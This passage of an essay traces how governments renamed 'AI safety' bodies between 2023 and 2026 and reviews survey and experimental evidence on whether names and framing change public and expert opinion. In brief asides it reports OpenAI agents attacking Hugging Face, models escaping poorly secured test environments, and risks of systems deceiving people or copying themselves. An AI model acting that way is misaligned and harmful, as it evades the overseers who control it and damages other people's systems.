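| December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Concentrates on methods of testing |
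| May 2026 | AI Safety Consortium (US) | NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium | Adds innovation and adoption |
| November 2026 | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (US military) | Super Intelligence Office | None |

### The institutes of 2023 and 2024

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would test how useful advanced models were to criminals and weapon-makers, how they affected society (including bias, privacy and democracy), how well their safeguards stood up to attack, and whether they could lead to "loss of control", in which people can no longer restrain a system that deceives them or copies itself. It would not decide whether companies could release a model, and it would never certify one as safe.

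Both bias and extinction fitted this mandate, which was close to the broad Safety Conception that Harding and Kirk-Giannini later defended. The American institute began in the same weeks, after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and was part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2024 NIST based the institute's strategy on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. That November, institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission formed a network. According to its mission statement, International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), they aimed to minimise harm by working together on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at every level of development.

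The word disappeared from the summits' titles sooner. The second summit, in May 2024, was called the AI Seoul Summit, although governments issued a statement there about cooperation on "AI Safety Science". The third, in Paris in February 2025, was the AI Action Summit. The Seoul summit took place while Biden was still president and governments were still setting up new safety institutes, so the change of government in Washington cannot explain everything that followed.

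### How "safety" came to sound like censorship

Social media companies had "trust and safety" departments long before governments had AI safety institutes. These departments dealt with material such as pornography and racist abuse, so many people in the technology industry thought of a safety team as the group that decided what users could post. Once chatbots became popular, companies also had to decide what they could say, and the older meaning of "safety" carried over easily. The British plan of 2023 listed chatbots that promoted "skewed or radical views" among the harms of AI, which a suspicious reader could take as a plan to police opinions.

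Some readers were suspicious from the beginning. The New York Sun's *In the Name of ‘Safety’ and ‘Trust,’ Biden Embraces Global Technopanic* responded to the American institute by asking whether government control of AI was any less of a threat than AI itself. In 2024 the Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's order, saying in its platform that the order imposed "radical left-wing ideas", according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026).

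In his Paris speech, Vice-President Vance predicted that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", the Journal reported. The transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) records several objections, none of them about extinction. He wanted AI to stay free from ideological bias and never become a tool for censorship. He agreed that the internet should be a safe place, but he distinguished between stopping a predator from preying on a child and stopping an adult from reading an opinion that the government considers misinformation. He also thought that heavy regulation could kill the industry and would favour established companies.

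In early March 2025, according to Biometric Update, NIST told scientists who worked with its institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. A month earlier, Andrew Ng had recommended the term "responsible AI" over "AI safety". NIST dropped both, which suggests that its new leaders objected less to the word "safety" than to political ideas they associated with all three phrases.

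In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop buying from AI companies whose chatbots showed partisan bias. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he told a summit in Washington. Michigan Public (2025) reported that his order described diversity programmes, critical race theory and "transgenderism" as "an existential threat to reliable AI". The White House also planned to remove references to diversity and misinformation from the federal guidelines on AI safety.

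People working on extinction risk had little to do with any of this, but they shared a name with people who worked on bias and hate speech. The broad name had helped them find allies among machine learning researchers in 2016, and by 2025 it was also bringing them opponents who objected to that other work. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* noted that, in some people's minds, "AI safety" had grown to include emotional harm, a highly partisan subject. A narrower name might have avoided that complaint, but it would not have satisfied Vance, who opposed precautionary regulation of AI whatever the reason for it.

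### Britain chooses "security"

At a security conference in Munich three days after Vance spoke, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected the institute's concern with chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Fortune (2025) interpreted this as excluding disinformation too.

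Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. But its stated plans did change, since the 2023 plan had included testing for biased outputs and systemic discrimination. Hogarth may still have been right about the institute's daily work, because new organisations don't always do everything they plan. If so, the new name was partly a better description of what the institute was already doing.

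Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. He thought the change matched what the public expected of such an institute. He cited the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, to argue that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. He told Parliament the same thing that day, according to Parallel Parliament (2025).

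After the renaming, the institute kept working on loss of control but dropped bias. This was a fairly good result for existential-risk work. It resembled the separation Yudkowsky had asked for, with different people working on extinction and unfair loans, though a stranger would not guess from the word "security" that the institute also studies models that might escape control. The Center for AI Policy points out that the Chinese word *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security", so the new name would hardly have looked different in Chinese.

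AI Now (2025), a research institute critical of the technology industry, was more worried about the military. It saw the partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence, where the models' cyber weaknesses could threaten national security. The government described the partnership as a way to assess risks. Assessing risks is different from using AI in defence, but the same experts may well do both.

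The timing makes a political motive likely. Britain, like the United States, had just refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Vance's speech is very unlikely to have been the only cause, because a new team and several partnerships take longer than three days to arrange, but British officials already knew what the new American government thought of "safety". The government probably changed the institute's name and removed bias from its mandate for political reasons, and the rest of the work continued. The institute's one-line mission on the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page now uses neither "safety" nor "security". It is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

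### America chooses "standards" and "innovation"

The American change was much more hostile. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

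Yet most of the tasks that followed were familiar. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to make voluntary agreements with AI companies, test their models for national security risks and help write voluntary standards. It also wanted CAISI to compare American AI with that of rival countries, search foreign systems for hidden backdoors and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the body's main role stayed more or less the same. Writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the body's core mission under a new name.

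Under its new mandate, CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The word "demonstrable" could have mattered more than the loss of "safety". Testers can demonstrate that a model knows how to break into a computer. Weaker models may also show early signs of escaping control, but nobody can demonstrate in advance that a superintelligence would do so. On a strict reading, the mandate would therefore leave out most of what existential-risk researchers fear.

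CAISI does not seem to have interpreted it strictly. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written in mid-2026, reported that the centre was still testing frontier models much as it had under Biden. The centre also still had a head of AI safety, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, although "safety" had been dropped from its name.

CAISI lacked influence. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly because the administration disliked Anthropic, where he had worked. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about testing agreements with three companies, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The centre seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government forced the model offline, but the results had little effect on that decision.

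Britain's institute also dropped "safety" from its name, and it has prospered. It has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times as many staff. OpenAI and Anthropic credit it with finding several weaknesses in their recent models, but credit CAISI with none in their reports on the same models. The two bodies dropped the word less than four months apart, so dropping it explains little of the difference between them. In the American case, a change of politics led to the new name, and later political quarrels limited what the centre could achieve.

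NIST renamed its consortium of outside partners in May 2026. The consortium began in 2024 with about 200 member organisations and later grew to about 280. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST had never published records of the group's meetings or achievements, so outsiders cannot tell whether its work changed. The consortium's six new task groups cover subjects such as chemical and biological security, the risks and impacts of AI, and the "bias and limitations" of generative tools. The renaming was meant to leave "safety" behind, but the consortium still covers bias, one of the subjects that had made the word unpopular with Republicans.

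### A method without a purpose

In December 2025 the international network dropped "safety" from its name, as its two most prominent members had already done. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to evolving priorities and the speed of AI development, and announced that Britain would coordinate the group. The members stayed the same. Testing had been one of their four original priorities, so the new name describes work they already did.

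The network's new name leaves out why its members do this work. People can measure a model's abilities in order to restrain it, to sell it or to find out whether a rival country is ahead. The 2024 mission statement mentioned minimising harm, whereas the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, now described trust as the foundation of progress. Krueger had recommended describing technical work literally and keeping "existential safety" for its purpose, but the network followed only the first recommendation.

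A name that doesn't state a purpose may be easier for ten governments to agree on, and the network has continued to produce useful work. In 2026 it met in Seoul and completed its first guidance for independent evaluators, which covers how to choose suitable tests, compare results fairly and draw out everything a model can do. The guidance would be just as useful for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release.

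Singapore and Canada take part in the renamed network without having had to drop "safety" from their own institutes' names. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) mentions contributions from the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. France has a National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security.

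The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, gained the word "safety". Governments at Bletchley commissioned it as a "State of the Science" report, and it had its new title by the time Kyle cited it in 2025. The report summarises research and, from the outset, was not supposed to recommend policies. That may have helped it keep the title, since a politician who dislikes regulation has less to fear from a summary of the evidence than from an official body that tests companies' products.

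### "Super intelligence"

In September 2026 the American government also replaced the term "AI". Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. A week later he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Laws, existing contracts and historical documents can keep the old term.

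The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, that means machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people, which seems to include spam filters. The official term therefore means something very different from what researchers call "superintelligence".

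The administration says it is replacing the term because the 70-year-old name no longer fits today's systems. In a White House fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the administration objects that "artificial" suggests merely imitating or automating human intelligence. The Hindustan Times offers a more practical motive, that AI had become unpopular. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

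In October Trump went further and posted that the White House considered anyone who still used the term "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" Salon confirmed an Axios report that the government's official site displayed "SI.gov" in massive letters on its front page, but that its address was still ai.gov and typing in SI.gov produced an error message.

Federal agencies followed, changing the name for political reasons but leaving the work the same. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* shows that CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by 12 October. On 23 October the Marine Corps told its personnel to use the new term, adding that it covered the same technologies and that the rules on security, privacy and responsible use had not changed. In November the military's main AI office became the Super Intelligence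 Office. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported a new logo and web address, and a promise that existing programmes would continue uninterrupted.

### What companies call it

Elon Musk promised to rename his company SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, told Fox News that he liked the new term because nobody wants an artificial sweetener. The newsletter Dossier used "SI" throughout an article on the subject and changed "OpenAI" to "OpenSI". One of its readers replied that serious people should not use the term.

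Companies still use the word "safety", at least to describe how they build AI. On the day of the order, technology executives met Trump at the White House and then briefed reporters on an accord about developing super intelligence safely. DNA's *Trump renames AI as 'Super Intelligence'* quotes Amodei as saying that "we can win safely" by working with the president. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta avoided the word and spoke of giving people confidence that the technology "works in the way we intended", which is close to a definition of alignment. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, has a product called the Open Agent Safety Platform. In each case, safety is something a company adds to AI development or achieves while winning. Tegmark's Camp A could accept all of these uses, but campaigners for a halt complain about this kind of language.

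Dossier makes a similar distinction from the opposing position. It calls "alignment", "risk" and "safety" loaded terms that imply a conscious machine bent on extinction, but it has no objection to "SI safety" when the phrase refers to access controls, monitoring and human approval. It argues that a badly secured test environment was the cause in every public case of a supposedly rogue model. That may explain how a system got out, but not why OpenAI's agents went on to attack Hugging Face. A movement could not satisfy this critic by changing its name, because the critic objects to the belief that AI might cause extinction.

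### Does the new word settle the question?

An opinion article in Talking Points Memo argues that the order has three effects beyond flattering the technology. First, when the government and the largest companies describe superintelligence as something America should lead in, people stop asking whether to build it and start asking how to win. Second, this speeds up the race with China. Third, warnings that superintelligence is coming lose force if the president has already announced its arrival. The article points to Musk, who spent years warning that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence and then stood beside Trump as Trump declared the start of the new era.

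The first two effects are hard to separate from the policy itself. In February 2025, Vance was already promising that America would keep its lead, and he called the technology "AI". An administration that wants to lead will try to do so whatever the technology is called. At most, the new word makes the goal sound more definite. "Leading in AI" might mean making better medical software, while "leading in superintelligence" refers specifically to what Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build.

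The third effect is more plausible because the order changes the meaning of sentences that use the word. A reader who knows only the official definition would conclude that the signatories of the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* wanted to ban chatbots and spam filters. An opponent could also argue that superintelligence is already here and everyone is still alive. A president blurred the term by signing an order, whereas "AGI" became blurred through years of loose usage.

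The term "super intelligence" could also work against the people who chose it, because it may sound more frightening than "artificial intelligence" to a public that already wants stricter guardrails. Officials who have to write about the risks of super intelligence will also sound rather like Bostrom, even if they don't intend to.

Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a definition for federal law. A legal threshold set well above today's systems would answer the complaint that the 2025 statement was too vague, and give campaigners a clear target for a ban. But Trump asked for a definition that reflects the capabilities described in his order, which is about systems that already exist. A law using that definition would make it harder to ban only the more powerful systems that campaigners fear.

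## Do names change opinion and priorities? The evidence

Almost everyone in the dispute over "AI safety" assumes that names affect what people think and do. Muehlhauser expected a better name to attract researchers, critics of the word "safety" think it hides the option of not building superintelligence, and Trump ordered a new name for the whole technology. Researchers could test this assumption by describing the same work to many people, calling it "AI safety" for a random half and "AI existential safety" for the rest, and asking everyone what the field should do. Any difference would be a framing effect, a change in judgement caused by wording rather than content. No such experiment has come to light, so the evidence has to come from studies that resemble it in some respects.

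Several of those studies tested messages rather than names. A message makes a claim, such as that AI might kill everyone, and gives people a reason to believe it or to worry, whereas people may hear a name many times without thinking about it. An argument about extinction might therefore change someone's mind even if the name "AI existential safety" would not.

### Names for the field

The closest thing to a direct test is a set of three pilot surveys by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate how much they liked each of several names and descriptions connected with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

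In one survey, about 2,100 American adults saw a name, a description or both. "Existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" shared a description, which mentioned pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology. When shown without a description, "global catastrophic risk reduction" was among the more popular names. "Existential security" did rather badly, and "longtermism", the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, did worst. This counts slightly against "AI existential safety", but "existential security" differs from "global catastrophic risk reduction" in more than one word, and neither name mentions AI.

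Most of the names were more popular when they came with a description. Without one, many people gave a neutral answer, probably because they did not know what the name meant. "Longtermism" was still the least popular when people saw only its description, so they seem to have disliked the idea as well as the word. A name probably matters most to people who hear nothing else about the subject.

In another survey, about 1,200 British adults rated several names, each shown with a description. "AI safety" scored 6.00 on average, "global catastrophic risk reduction" 5.95 and "longtermism" 4.75. Rethink Priorities estimated that 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism, but only 51% would rate it above global catastrophic risk reduction. These scores cannot isolate the effect of a name, because each name had its own description and stood for a different idea. Each person also rated every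 item, which encourages comparisons that people rarely make in ordinary life.

The British public seems to like "AI safety" once somebody explains it. That won't reassure critics who think the name is too agreeable, but it counts against a worry raised in Transformer that the public's view of "AI safety" is very hard to separate from its view of effective altruism. British respondents rated effective altruism only slightly lower than AI safety, so any association between the two can't have done much harm. Many people may not make the association at all. Most people respond to the movement with "Who are you guys?", according to Akshyae Singh, who trains content creators to talk about AI safety and is quoted in the same Transformer article.

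Rethink Priorities' remaining survey, of about 1,400 Americans, left out the names and compared two descriptions of each of eight causes. For AI, half the respondents read about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, and the other half read about preventing threats from advanced AI that could lead to human extinction. The more controversial description of a cause was generally less popular, by a large margin for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds. But the two descriptions of pandemic preparedness were about equally popular, although one mentioned the destruction of humanity. Rethink Priorities suggests that Covid-19 may have made such warnings sound less alarmist. The two AI descriptions differ in several ways, so even a large gap between them would not show that the word "extinction" was responsible.

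People are also bad at guessing the results. Rethink Priorities let users of the forecasting site Manifold bet on six of them, and the bettors got four wrong. For example, they wrongly expected the British public to prefer "effective giving" to "AI safety". None of the forecasts was more than 72% confident, but the outcome suggests that intuition is a poor guide to choosing a name, and most of the debate about "AI safety" has relied on it.

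### Words for the technology

Other researchers have tested different terms for an AI system rather than for the field. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues gave each of 397 people one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "robot" or "artificial intelligence", with no further information about the system. "Artificial intelligence" sounded more complex than "automated system", less controllable than "computer program" and more humanlike than most of the other terms. The choice of term explained 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, 14% in how controllable and 11% in how complex.

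The same people then judged whether such a system or a human would do better at 13 tasks, and the term made no significant difference. People rated systems about 1.7 points lower at diagnosing mental illness than at identifying faces, whereas ratings for any other term differed from those for "artificial intelligence" by at most 0.14 points. Langer and colleagues think the comparison with humans may have led people to treat every term as simply meaning "not a human". In their second experiment, 622 people read about a system that assigned or evaluated someone's work, and the term did affect judgements such as how much they trusted it.

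Opinions about policy may be harder to change. In one survey, 2,000 Americans said whether the technology needed careful management. The survey called it "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots", and the answers did not depend on the term. If these results carry over to Trump's "super intelligence", the new term may lead people to imagine something more powerful and less controllable without changing what they want the government to do about it.

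### What happened with climate change

Climate campaigners have also argued about whether mild words conceal an emergency, and researchers have tested those words much more thoroughly than the terms used for AI risk. The results are discouraging for anyone who hopes a stronger name will rouse the public.

An early American experiment suggested that more people believed in "climate change" than in "global warming". The Psychologist reports that Soutter and Mõttus repeated it with 5,717 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. This time 88.8% agreed that climate change was happening and 88.0% agreed that global warming was. The difference was not statistically significant, and the wording did not matter in any of the three countries.

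More dramatic terms have done no better. In The Conversation (2024), researchers described a survey of 5,137 Americans, who were more concerned about "climate change" and "global warming" than about "climate crisis", "climate emergency" or "climate justice". The less familiar terms did not make people feel more urgency or become more willing to act. Legal Planet (2025), a blog on environmental law, quotes the researchers' caution against making too much of terminology, because the terms affected people's concern more than their support for policies, and political ideology mattered more than the terms did. Grist covered another study, in which reading "climate crisis" or "climate emergency" had no effect on public engagement. The largest of these experiments tested ten terms, including "carbon emissions" and "global boiling", on 6,132 people, first in 63 countries and then in a second group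 in the United States. None of the terms changed how willing people were to take action.

The climate results may not apply to AI. Most participants already had opinions about the climate, while few people have any about "AI existential safety", and a name may do more to form a first impression than to change a settled one. Participants also encountered each term only briefly, so the experiments could not measure the effect of hearing it for 20 years. And "climate emergency" is a name for a problem, whereas "AI safety" is a name for work on one. Even so, the climate results suggest that replacing "safety" with a more frightening word is unlikely to increase public support for a halt much by itself.

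### Messages about extinction

Messages can change what people believe about AI, at least for a short time. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential threats from AI, others read five about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the 0.31-point increase was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

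Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of significance after correction. The effect disappeared in the larger third experiment. Whichever headlines people read, they thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

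This is good evidence against the distraction argument as a claim about ordinary readers. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, points out that institutions may behave differently. A person answering a survey can worry about both extinction and biased hiring, whereas a minister or funder has a limited budget and has to choose.

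*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public, but their method can only rank messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked message might still persuade many people. The survey also did not measure whether anyone signed a petition or called a politician. Each theme had three messages, so one weak message can lower the average. This happened to mental health, where a line about AI being a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt reality did so badly that it accounted for the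 theme's negative score.

Summaries have also overstated the finding. The abstract says that existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the results it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Transformer then reported that existential risk was last on the public's list of AI *concerns* in every demographic, which is a different claim, since people may worry about something without finding a slogan about it compelling. Most of the people who ran the test work for organisations that campaign on AI or study its long-term effects, and they wanted to find messages that work. That gave them a reason to report failures honestly, but they also had a strategy to recommend.

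Who gives a warning may matter less than whether something has already gone wrong. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second script replaced these warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks suddenly seemed plausible to them.

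Focus groups are small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, so the attack may not account for the whole difference between them. Conservatives in the groups were more willing to accept specific measures, such as requiring companies to have a "kill switch", than "more regulation" as a general idea. This suggests that they objected to the label more than to many of the things it covers.

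### Concern and salience

Polls measure public opinion about AI in two ways that give very different results. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about AI. Salience is how many people name AI when asked to choose the most important issue. Salience may matter more for policy, because politicians can often ignore a worry that doesn't affect how people vote.

Public concern about AI is high in the United States. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters in which 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under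 human control.

Fewer people see a high risk of extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which 33% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction, compared with 65% who saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs and 73% that it would hack secure computer systems. This doesn't show that "human control" is simply a more popular phrase than "extinction", because the question about control asks what the government should do and the question about extinction asks what is likely to happen. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can still want people to stay in control.

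Few Americans name AI as the most important problem facing the country. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1% named the advancement of computers or technology in August and September 2026, a category that includes more than AI. From May to July, the share was too small to round up to 1%. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of about half a percent. Climate and the environment also stood at 1%, after decades of argument about what to call the problem.

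The two results are compatible because the economy, immigration and the government itself are competing answers to the same question. Changing a name would not change that competition, but news might. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides after conversations with chatbots. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low even after the 2023 statement by company heads and scientists. Search data are a crude measure, since people can care about a subject without looking it up.

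Concern also rose during the two years when the British and American governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names. The public evidently did not need governments to use the word to be worried, though nobody can tell whether concern would have risen faster if they had kept it.

### The options on offer

Critics of the word "safety" are less concerned with how worried people are than with which options people consider. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely American voters that shows how much the options can matter. Voters chose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI. One policy was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe.

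| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

A ban was three times as popular when the alternative was no regulation as when it was mandatory standards. The institute found a similar but smaller effect for local data centres. Support for an identically worded ban on them fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centres with no rules for AI to data centres with safeguards.

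A name that removed an option from people's minds might therefore have a large effect on what they support. The institute's results are the best evidence here for the critics' premise, but they are indirect, because the institute told people which options they had and did not test whether the words "AI safety" lead anyone to forget about a ban. The results are also bad news for campaigners, since most voters preferred standards even when a ban was the other option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September poll of 2,051 adults, similarly found that most Americans wanted AI development to slow down but very few wanted it to stop.

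Neither poll shows that people want companies to build superintelligence. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they had shown they could control it. This sounds much like the 2025 statement against superintelligence, yet only 21% chose the ban over mandatory standards. Some voters may have thought the standards would achieve the same thing, especially since the survey described them as preventing AI from evading human control. People also tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when offered no alternative.

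The institute interprets its results as support for "safe deployment" rather than an outright ban, and calls the people who hold this view the "AI safety majority". This uses "safety" to mean the alternative to a ban, which is how critics fear people will understand the word.

### What AI researchers know

A name might matter more inside the field, where it can affect who reads what. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics, about the vocabulary of AI safety. Of these, 47% said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. The figure was 23% for scalable oversight, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and 21% for instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. (The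 abstract says that only 21% had *heard* of instrumental convergence, but the question allowed for weaker degrees of familiarity.)

People who knew these terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. Worried people may equally seek out the research, or both results may partly reflect the safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms from their jobs. The relationship was also weak in places. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so one explains only about 5% of the variation in the other.

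Field also tried to change the experts' minds. Each read one of four passages, including an argument about alignment by Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, and a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. The passages had no clear effect on their opinions. If a passage from a leading researcher doesn't noticeably change experts' opinions, changing two words in the name of their field probably won't either. However, only 87 people reached this part of the survey, too few to detect a small effect. About 90% of the people Field emailed never replied, and those who replied may have been unusually interested in the subject.

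Even these experts disagreed more about the size of catastrophic risks than about whether the work was respectable. Although 43% thought people generally overstated the risks, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, and only 17% thought safety work often slowed progress and wasted time. The survey had no question about what they understood by "AI safety", or whether they would have answered differently about "AI existential safety".

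### Funding and jobs

A name could influence research priorities without changing anyone's beliefs, by affecting who gets money. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* that organisations presenting themselves as AI safety groups depend on a few funders, while groups with a clear party allegiance or a narrower subject, such as security or labour, can draw on many more. He adds that politicians see the safety groups as a single bloc, so one group's failure damages the rest.

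Leicht gives no figures, and the name may not be the cause. The early safety groups had the same few funders because few other people took their concerns seriously, and those funders chose organisations that shared their views. A group that only changed its name would still need to convince new donors. Leicht wants organisations to become different from each other, and warns that pretending to be different would rarely work.

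Open Philanthropy, long the best-known funder of AI safety groups, recommended a grant of $88,240 to Rethink Priorities for experiments on how the public responds to different branding for effective altruism and longtermism. Because the general public does not award research grants, a more useful experiment would give experienced reviewers the same proposal, describe it to some as AI safety and to others as AI security or existential safety, and compare their scores.

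Grant records could show whether spending on particular subjects changed after a funder adopted a new name. But they would be hard to interpret if the funder changed its aims at the same time, as Britain's institute did.

Job titles are even easier to misread. A rise in the number of "AI safety researchers" might mean that companies hired people to do new work or gave existing staff a new title, so anyone counting titles would also have to read the job descriptions. An employer could run a better test by advertising the same job under two titles in comparable places and comparing who applied. The narrower title, "AI existential safety", might attract fewer applicants overall but more who want to work on extinction risk.
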